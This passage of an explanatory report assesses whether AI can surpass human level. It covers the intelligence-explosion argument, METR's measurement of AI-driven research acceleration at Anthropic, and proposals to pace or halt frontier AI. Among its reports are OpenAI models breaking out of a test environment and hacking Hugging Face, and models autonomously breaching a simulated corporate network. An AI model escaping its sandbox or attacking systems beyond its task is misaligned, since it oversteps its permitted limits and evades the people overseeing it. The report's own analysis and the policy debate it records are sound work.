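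They also argue that the need to test things in the real world slows progress. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designed it. This complicates Genewein and colleagues' definition, under which a superintelligence should beat a large group of experts and perhaps do so ten times faster. No system could be that much faster on tasks that consist mostly of waiting. It could only choose better experiments and run more of them at once.

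In *Political economy of superhuman AI*, Mehmet Ismail (2022) offers a proof that superhuman AI is impossible under certain conditions. To count as superhuman, an AI must beat a rational person in at least one game, never lose to that person in any game, and never play worse than an average human player. The proof assumes that the person can read the AI's strategy, always gives the best reply to it, and has a mind that the AI can't predict.

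The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the money on offer grows. In a simple version, whoever stops at move n gets n + 1 dollars and the other player gets n − 1. If the game has ten moves, a player who reaches the last one should stop. Knowing this, the other player should stop at move nine, and the same logic applies at every earlier move. By this reasoning, the first player should stop immediately and take $2.

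In long games, people usually continue for a while and earn more than they would by stopping at once. An AI that stopped at once would therefore do worse than average, so a superhuman AI must sometimes continue. But if it plans to stop at move ten, a person who can read the plan will stop at move nine and get $10, leaving the AI with $8. The AI is not superhuman if a person can beat it this way.

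The proof shows the advantage of reading an opponent's plans, but it doesn't establish a limit on intelligence. By this standard no person could be superior to another either, because anyone would lose the same game to a rational opponent who could read their mind. Ismail explains that the result fails if any one of its assumptions is false. The assumption about access is especially doubtful, since developers can read every weight of a large model and still can't predict much of what it will do. Sutton's forecast also doesn't require a machine that never loses at anything.

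### The record of 2026

Mathematics has provided the strongest evidence that AI can surpass human level outside games. In December 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through large numbers of conjectures "in the next few years". That happened about ten months later, on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the papers covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one list, and that the model had worked mostly from a single prompt.

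Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the average solution took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. The model that produced these solutions had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours and at greater expense. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* puts the computing cost of OpenAI's work on the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, at millions of dollars.

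One of the October results concerns multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of what neural networks do. The method taught in schools takes about n³ operations to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. Over several decades, people had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25. For tables with a million rows, this last reduction in theory cuts the number of operations roughly fivefold, but the method has other overhead, and nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

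These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on human text limits a model to what people have already done. On some problems, AI has outperformed an entire research field, which is close to the standard for superintelligence. But the model succeeded on only about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. OpenAI has not published the failures, so outsiders can't tell whether those problems were harder or needed a kind of thinking that the model lacks.

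The release also shows how hard it can be to evaluate an AI's work. Only 127 of the 372 problems came with code that lets a computer check the logic, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. Mathematicians may need years to work out exactly what the model achieved and how. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, none of which had a computer-checkable proof. In an open letter a month earlier, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, had warned that using open problems to test AI could end lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

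Computer security is another field where success is easy to check, because an attacker either gains control of a machine or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI run that found and confirmed nearly a thousand weaknesses in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The typical cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company would be a harder target.

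Progress is much less impressive elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues say that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks, reliable planning, and making decisions when their actions change the situation. Robots remain far behind people at ordinary physical work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* explains part of this pattern with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. People find movement and perception easy because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas our ancestors' survival did not depend on chess or algebra.

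Because of this unevenness, AI will reach superhuman ability at very different times in different fields. A system could prove theorems that no human can and still be unable to run a laboratory. Superintelligence requires superhuman ability in virtually all fields, so when it arrives depends on the slowest ones.

### From mathematics to other fields

AI progress shows no sign of stopping at human level in fields where a computer can check the work quickly. This is evidence about other fields only if the ability carries over or developers can build checkers for them. The same kind of general model now proves theorems, writes software and attacks networks, which suggests that some of the ability carries over. But Cheng and colleagues found with Qwen and Gemma that training in mathematics can make one model better at other tasks and another worse.

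Engineering, medicine and business lack quick checks, but they eventually produce results that don't depend on human opinion. A system could therefore surpass people in these fields, though it would learn more slowly than in mathematics. For a novel or a moral argument, human judgment is most of the evidence of quality, and it may not even be clear what superhuman ability would mean.

Medicine could provide a good test of whether AI can surpass experts in a field where each answer takes years. Experts carefully choose the drugs that enter human trials, yet around nine in ten are never approved. If drugs chosen by AI succeeded far more often, that would show superhuman judgment and be much better evidence about the rest of science than more theorems proved by AI.

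## What happens when AI does the research

AI research is expert work, and computers can test much of it quickly. If machines become better at it than people, progress beyond human level might speed up, because each improvement in AI would help produce the next.

### The intelligence-explosion argument

I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, in the paper that defined the ultraintelligent machine. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could do it better than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

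In 2010 Chalmers divided the argument into steps. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+, because people can extend the method that produced it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, because each generation of machines can design a better one.

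The argument depends mostly on step three, which assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines designs a successor that is 10 percent better, then after 50 generations the machines are 117 times as good as the first. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, they never get more than about 21 percent better than the first, however many generations there are.

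Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. As Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, even full automation of AI research need not cause an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers to AI that builds its successors alone. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same.

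### A simple growth model

Economists describe the race between growing effort and harder ideas with a formula like this one:

growth rate of A = c × R^x / A^y

A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A halves the compute needed for a given level of ability. R is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent x measures how much extra effort helps, and y measures how quickly improvements get harder as the software gets better.

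If y is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. The growth rate stays constant only if research effort keeps growing.

Once AI does all the research, better software supplies that extra effort. If AI researchers need half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many. In the simplest case, R grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(x − y). Progress speeds up if x is greater than y and slows down if x is smaller. The table shows three cases with y = 1, in which the first doubling takes a year.

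| x | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less | 0.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 15% more | 3.5 years | 20 years |

With x = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. No physical system can grow without limit, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow the growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity, though nobody knows at what point the slowdown would begin. Even with x = 0.8, software would become a thousand times more efficient in 20 years, with no additional chips or people.

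### Estimates of the ratio

Whether progress speeds up depends on the ratio x/y. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the ratio at about 1, the threshold above which progress speeds up.

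That estimate depends on numbers nobody outside the companies knows well. Estimates of past algorithmic progress range from about 2 to 50 times a year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while effort tripled, the ratio would be 2.1. Effort is also hard to measure, because companies do not publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold a year.

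Evidence from other kinds of software is inconclusive. In 2024 Ege Erdil and two colleagues estimated a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and above 1 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. All these figures come from periods when people did the research, and AI systems might run into difficulties at a different rate.

So far AI does only part of the research, so research effort does not double whenever software efficiency does. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much effort rises using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests into one scale. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to this index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent, because effort would then double along with efficiency. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised productivity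 by 9 percent since coding agents arrived, so doubling efficiency increases effort by only about half.

On these figures the feedback is too weak, though it seems to be getting stronger. But the threshold depends heavily on the ratio x/y. If the ratio were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, below the estimate of 9 percent. In a note on the paper, two of its authors at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR 2026).

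### What could slow the feedback

The best-documented obstacle to faster progress is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the agent can find only the easier ideas, like a robot that can reach only the lower branches, it produces a burst of progress and then leaves the harder work to people.

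AI may also improve some parts of a system and not others. Suppose a training run uses half its compute on a process that AI can improve and half on one that it can't. Making the first process a million times more efficient would only halve the total compute needed. Some parts have little room for improvement. If a chip already does useful arithmetic 50 percent of the time, better programs can at most double its output. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

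**Experiments.** An AI company uses most of its research compute to try out ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10 percent of this compute on final training runs in 2024. If an experiment needs 1,000 chips for a day and the company has 10,000 free, it can run ten a day, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. More researchers could still choose better experiments or find ways to learn from smaller ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labor can replace compute. Labor replaced compute easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in the version that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

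AI might earn enough money to pay for more chips, or design better ones, but a new chip factory takes years to build. If AI progress sped up within months, the gains would have to come mainly from better software running on existing chips.

It is easy to test whether a program runs faster on a chip. Testing a new network design may take a large training run, since some ideas that work in small models fail in big ones. AI should therefore speed up work on faster programs more than work on new designs. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at research on algorithms without improving as much at other work. That would speed up AI research but would not yet be superintelligence.

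*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), gives reasons to expect rapid progress despite these constraints. The world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the amount of cognitive work AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people do and its output grew tenfold a year, it would match people after two years and do ten times as much after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with smaller gains in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development.

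### The evidence from Anthropic

By 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work at leading companies. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its coding agent. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

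Direct measurements are difficult. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, but gave reasons to suspect that even these figures are too high. In an experiment comparing developers' work with and without AI, more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without it, which probably made the measured benefit too small (METR, 2026).

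The most detailed evidence came on November 5, 2026, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025, using the company's own version of the Epoch index and including unreleased models.

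Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

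METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. People still led the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

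Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Individual gains also don't produce an equal gain for the company. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, doing everything else 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast.

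Anthropic had the right to remove anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says it saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but that its understanding changed several times and it is not confident. Outsiders can't check this conclusion, which matters more for the forecast than the measured speed-up does. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would also help other companies go faster.

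### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

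In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't confirm that AI had already doubled the speed of research.

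### Reasons for doubt

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one skeptic of intelligence explosions said the METR assessment "is missing too much" because of the redactions. Other critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in the measurement. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast by comparison.

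Another explanation is that developers found a better kind of model. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. This could account for part of a speed-up even if AI contributed nothing to the research. It explains the latest acceleration at Anthropic less well, because reasoning models were already common before October 2025.

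Even if AI doubled the speed of research, that would not show that an explosion had begun. Suppose each gain in software efficiency leads, through better AI researchers, to a further gain half as large. The gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 times the original. Progress would become twice as fast and then stay at that speed, as long as staff and chips kept growing as before. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also distinguishes acceleration from self-sustaining feedback, and adds that feedback can become self-sustaining before any acceleration is visible. Forecasters therefore need to know how much each gain contributes to the next, but there is little public evidence on this.

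### Forecasts of when it will happen

The METR assessment nevertheless changed many forecasts. In its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that in December 2025 the group moved its forecast for fully automated coding to the 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034.

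Eleven months later it reversed course. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was the estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the new forecast shares most of that estimate's weaknesses. The reversal also shows how sensitive such forecasts are to a few data points. In the growth model, a small change in x can switch the forecast from a slowdown to an explosion.

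thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones describes the more common view among AI safety researchers as a few years rather than a few months for the most extreme risks. These dates are all much earlier than Sutton's even chance of human-level AI within fifteen years, which he gave before most of this evidence existed.

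### Whether the bitter lesson would still hold

AIs that do research could also change how general methods compare with built-in knowledge. Unlike human experts, AI experts could multiply as fast as computation. Patel therefore asked Sutton whether it would make sense to have millions of AI experts hand-craft solutions again.

Sutton resisted the premise, saying that if researchers had already built AGI, "then we're done". He also argued that AIs no better than people would have no superhuman knowledge to pass on, and asked why anyone would use another agent's expertise when AlphaZero had done so well by learning from its own experience. He was more interested in whether an AI should use extra computing power to enlarge itself or to send out copies to learn different things. He warned that knowledge brought back by a copy might contain viruses or hidden goals.

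His argument about superhuman knowledge is weak. AlphaGo's developers were far from superhuman at Go, yet they built a program that was. Researchers only need to know how to improve a system, and they can test whether an improvement works without being able to match the system's performance themselves.

He was right, however, to treat the lesson as an observation about the past that may not hold in the future. Built-in knowledge has lost because expert time is scarce and experts' assumptions are often slightly false. A million AI researchers would solve only the first problem if they kept the same false assumptions, but they could also test their assumptions and replace the bad ones much faster than people do. Stockfish's volunteers already test proposed changes in thousands of games against the current version. AI researchers could propose new rules for the program as fast as computers could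 test them.

Hand-crafted knowledge would then scale with compute, because crafting it would be a form of search. It would still use chips that could otherwise be used for learning. Writing special rules should be worthwhile where exact rules exist or a program has to run on very little compute, while learning should keep its advantage in messier subjects such as vision. The bitter lesson might still apply to the AI that does the research but no longer to many of the programs it writes.

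## Whether people could choose to stop

The evidence on whether people could choose to stop comes mostly from history and economics. Nothing about search or learning shows that people must build whatever they can.

### Why stopping looks hard

Sutton thinks nobody could stop the research because no authority or consensus governs the world, which is the first of his four steps. If one country bans the research, another can carry on. But countries have restrained technologies without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, which is hard to reconcile with a future that nobody can refuse.

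Competition makes agreement harder. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that stopped for a year could lose its whole lead.

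Falling costs would also let more people build advanced AI. Genewein and colleagues imagine a world in which almost anyone could pay a few dollars for a run like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Suppose training a dangerous system costs $10 billion today. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, training the same system will cost about $5 million in five years. Governments might be able to watch everyone who can spend $10 billion, but far more organizations can spend $5 million.

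The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version of the argument in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His technological completion conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He gives no timescale, and he names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach, however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology within their reach, even though research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence that left other science alone would be a counterexample, so using the conjecture to argue that such a ban would fail assumes the conclusion.

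### Technological determinism

Simultaneous invention is some of the best evidence for strong technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own logic whatever people want. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, both filed patent papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876. If Bell had given up, the world would still have had telephones. But a list of inventions can't include the ones that nobody made, and the telephone isn't evidence of what happens when all the possible inventors agree to hold back.

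Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and one of Genewein's co-authors, proposed in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that economic and military competition pushes societies to adopt new technology. Groups that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger in war tend to defeat or outgrow groups that don't, or frighten them into adopting it too. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, for example, the country adopted Western weapons, railways and factories within a few decades. Dafoe argues that competition explains broad trends across many societies, but that people's choices matter more on a smaller scale.

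This kind of selection favors technology that helps whoever adopts it. If people can't control a superintelligence, building one gives them no lasting advantage. But competitors could still build one if they misjudged the danger, and a single misjudgment might be enough.

### When it makes sense to race

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down without seriously examining it. She also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In a standard arms race, each side does better by building more weapons, whatever the other side does. But if advanced AI is likely to harm its builders too, racing may be against their own interests. She later compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may break the ice and drown everyone.

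A simple game shows how much the choice to race depends on the danger. Two companies each choose to race or to be careful, and the winner gets 100 points while the loser gets none. The chance of a disaster, in which nobody wins, is 5 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one races and 30 percent if both race. If there is no disaster, each company has an even chance of winning when both make the same choice, but a company that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. The table gives one company's average score.

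| Points lost in a disaster | Both careful | Races alone | Careful alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 72 | 8 | 35 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 32 | −32 | −25 |
| 400 | 27.5 | −8 | −72 | −85 |

If a disaster is no worse than losing the race, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. If the penalty for a disaster is 200 points, each company does best by copying the other. If the penalty is 400, a company does better by being careful even when its rival races. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore slow a race without any treaty, but a company that thinks the risk is negligible will still race.

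The 200-point case also shows how calling something inevitable can help make it so. In that case, a company does better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 56 percent likely to be careful too. If both companies hear that the other will certainly go ahead, both race, and the prediction comes true. As well as trust, the companies need some way to check on each other, because a company that wrongly trusts its rival gets the worst result, −32.

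A race can also continue after its original reason has gone. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove many of the scientists who built the American one. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience.

### Technologies that people restrained

Grace and others point to technologies that people gave up or held back. Four conditions helped, and AI shares only some of them.

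| Technology | Easy to see | Few suppliers | Weak demand | Moral agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No | No | In most armies | Strong |
| Human cloning | No | Few skilled laboratories | Yes | Strong |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | In some countries | Divided |
| Training the most advanced AI | The largest sites | Yes, for chips | No | Divided |

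The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975. Most people found them repugnant, and armies could give them up fairly easily because the weapons act slowly, may infect the attacker's own troops and add little for a country with nuclear weapons. But the treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a program with tens of thousands of workers after joining. An AI ban without inspections would be harder to maintain, because many more people want what AI offers.

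Human cloning is the closest precedent for superintelligence, because people held back before anyone had done it. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, the risks to the child are high, and few people want a clone of themselves. The precedent is imperfect, because nobody expected human cloning to earn trillions of dollars or win wars.

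Supersonic passenger flight ended without a treaty. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but it burned so much fuel that few people could afford the fares, and its noise led the United States to ban civil supersonic flight over land. This may prove to be only a long delay, because in 2025 President Donald Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, and at least one company is developing a new supersonic airliner. AI already has more than a billion users, so the industry is unlikely to drop it for lack of interest.

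Austria built a nuclear power station, voted in 1978 not to use it and never switched it on. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Governments could enforce these decisions because reactors are huge, need licenses and come from few suppliers, and because other sources of electricity were available. Large AI data centers are also hard to hide. But other countries kept building reactors, and a superintelligence built in any country could affect all the others.

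These cases refute the idea that people always use whatever technology they can develop. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's conjecture, which is about obtaining capabilities rather than using them. Airlines had already flown Concorde and armies had already made biological weapons, so only human cloning counts against the conjecture. Even there, 30 years is a short test. Advocates of restraint also chose these examples after the outcome was known, as Sutton did with his own examples.

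### Scarce chips as a means of control

Nuclear weapons offer a partial model for controlling AI. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine countries have them today, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are so hard to make. Training the most advanced AI requires chips that are also hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and it relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Governments could track the chips, license large data centers and inspect what runs in them.

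Unlike uranium, a chip becomes more useful as algorithms improve. In the earlier example of a system that costs $10 billion to train, five years of progress in both chips and algorithms would lower the cost to $5 million, while progress in chips alone would lower it only to about $1.3 billion. A limit on chips would therefore weaken quickly unless it became stricter every year or also covered research on algorithms, which needs far less equipment and is much harder to detect.

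### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

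The employees ask for much less in their July 2026 statement. They request US support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that preparing to slow down is different from slowing down now. A month before the statement, Anthropic had said that it would be good to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

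The US government has shown that it can stop a release. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that the government blocked powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI earlier that year, citing national security, and that both companies complied until it reversed the orders.

Some people would restrict only the release of AI models. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares the models to drugs, which laboratories can develop freely but must test before selling. But AI can do harm before release, which weakens the comparison. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

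That incident helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to prevent later risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models are capable enough to learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian ones.

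Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's plan gives China some reason for suspicion. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

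On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. According to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei published a more detailed plan on November 30. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists its five parts, which would apply only to the leading developers:

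- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a new model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training or release.
- Outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

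The waiting period matters more as AI speeds up research. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each generation of models with help from the last. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 210 days, which is less than twice as long. If AI cuts the development time to 30 days, the same wait stretches the cycle to 120 days, which is four times as long. However much AI sped up its research, the company could never get through more than about four generations a year. But the wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves, so the plan also needs thresholds of ability, for which Amodei proposes no values.

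On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, as if the model were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Perplexity is easy to measure but can miss abilities that come from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so OpenAI would also use other tests.

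Other politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen had found no new laws and no real enforcement (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026).

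### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, has charged that Amodei's plan is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes the economic argument that audits are a fixed cost, so a $20 million audit is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but twice the budget of a startup with $10 million. The article also objects that METR, the likely evaluator, has ties to Anthropic's investors.

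The cost argument is weaker against the November plan, which exempts smaller companies. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as also wanting AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the new rules. The worry about evaluators is harder to dismiss, because someone has to choose them and few people outside the industry have the expertise needed.

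Sacks's better argument is that the leading companies don't need permission to hold back. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could agree not to build superintelligence. Both have slowed down a little on their own. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January and, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports, now waits 14 days before using a new model in research on its successor.

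These steps show that some delay is possible despite competition, but they lasted only weeks, and Google kept releasing new models in the meantime. A formal agreement between rivals to slow down might also break US antitrust law, which is one reason Amodei wants the government involved.

### Delay, a conditional halt and permanent abstention

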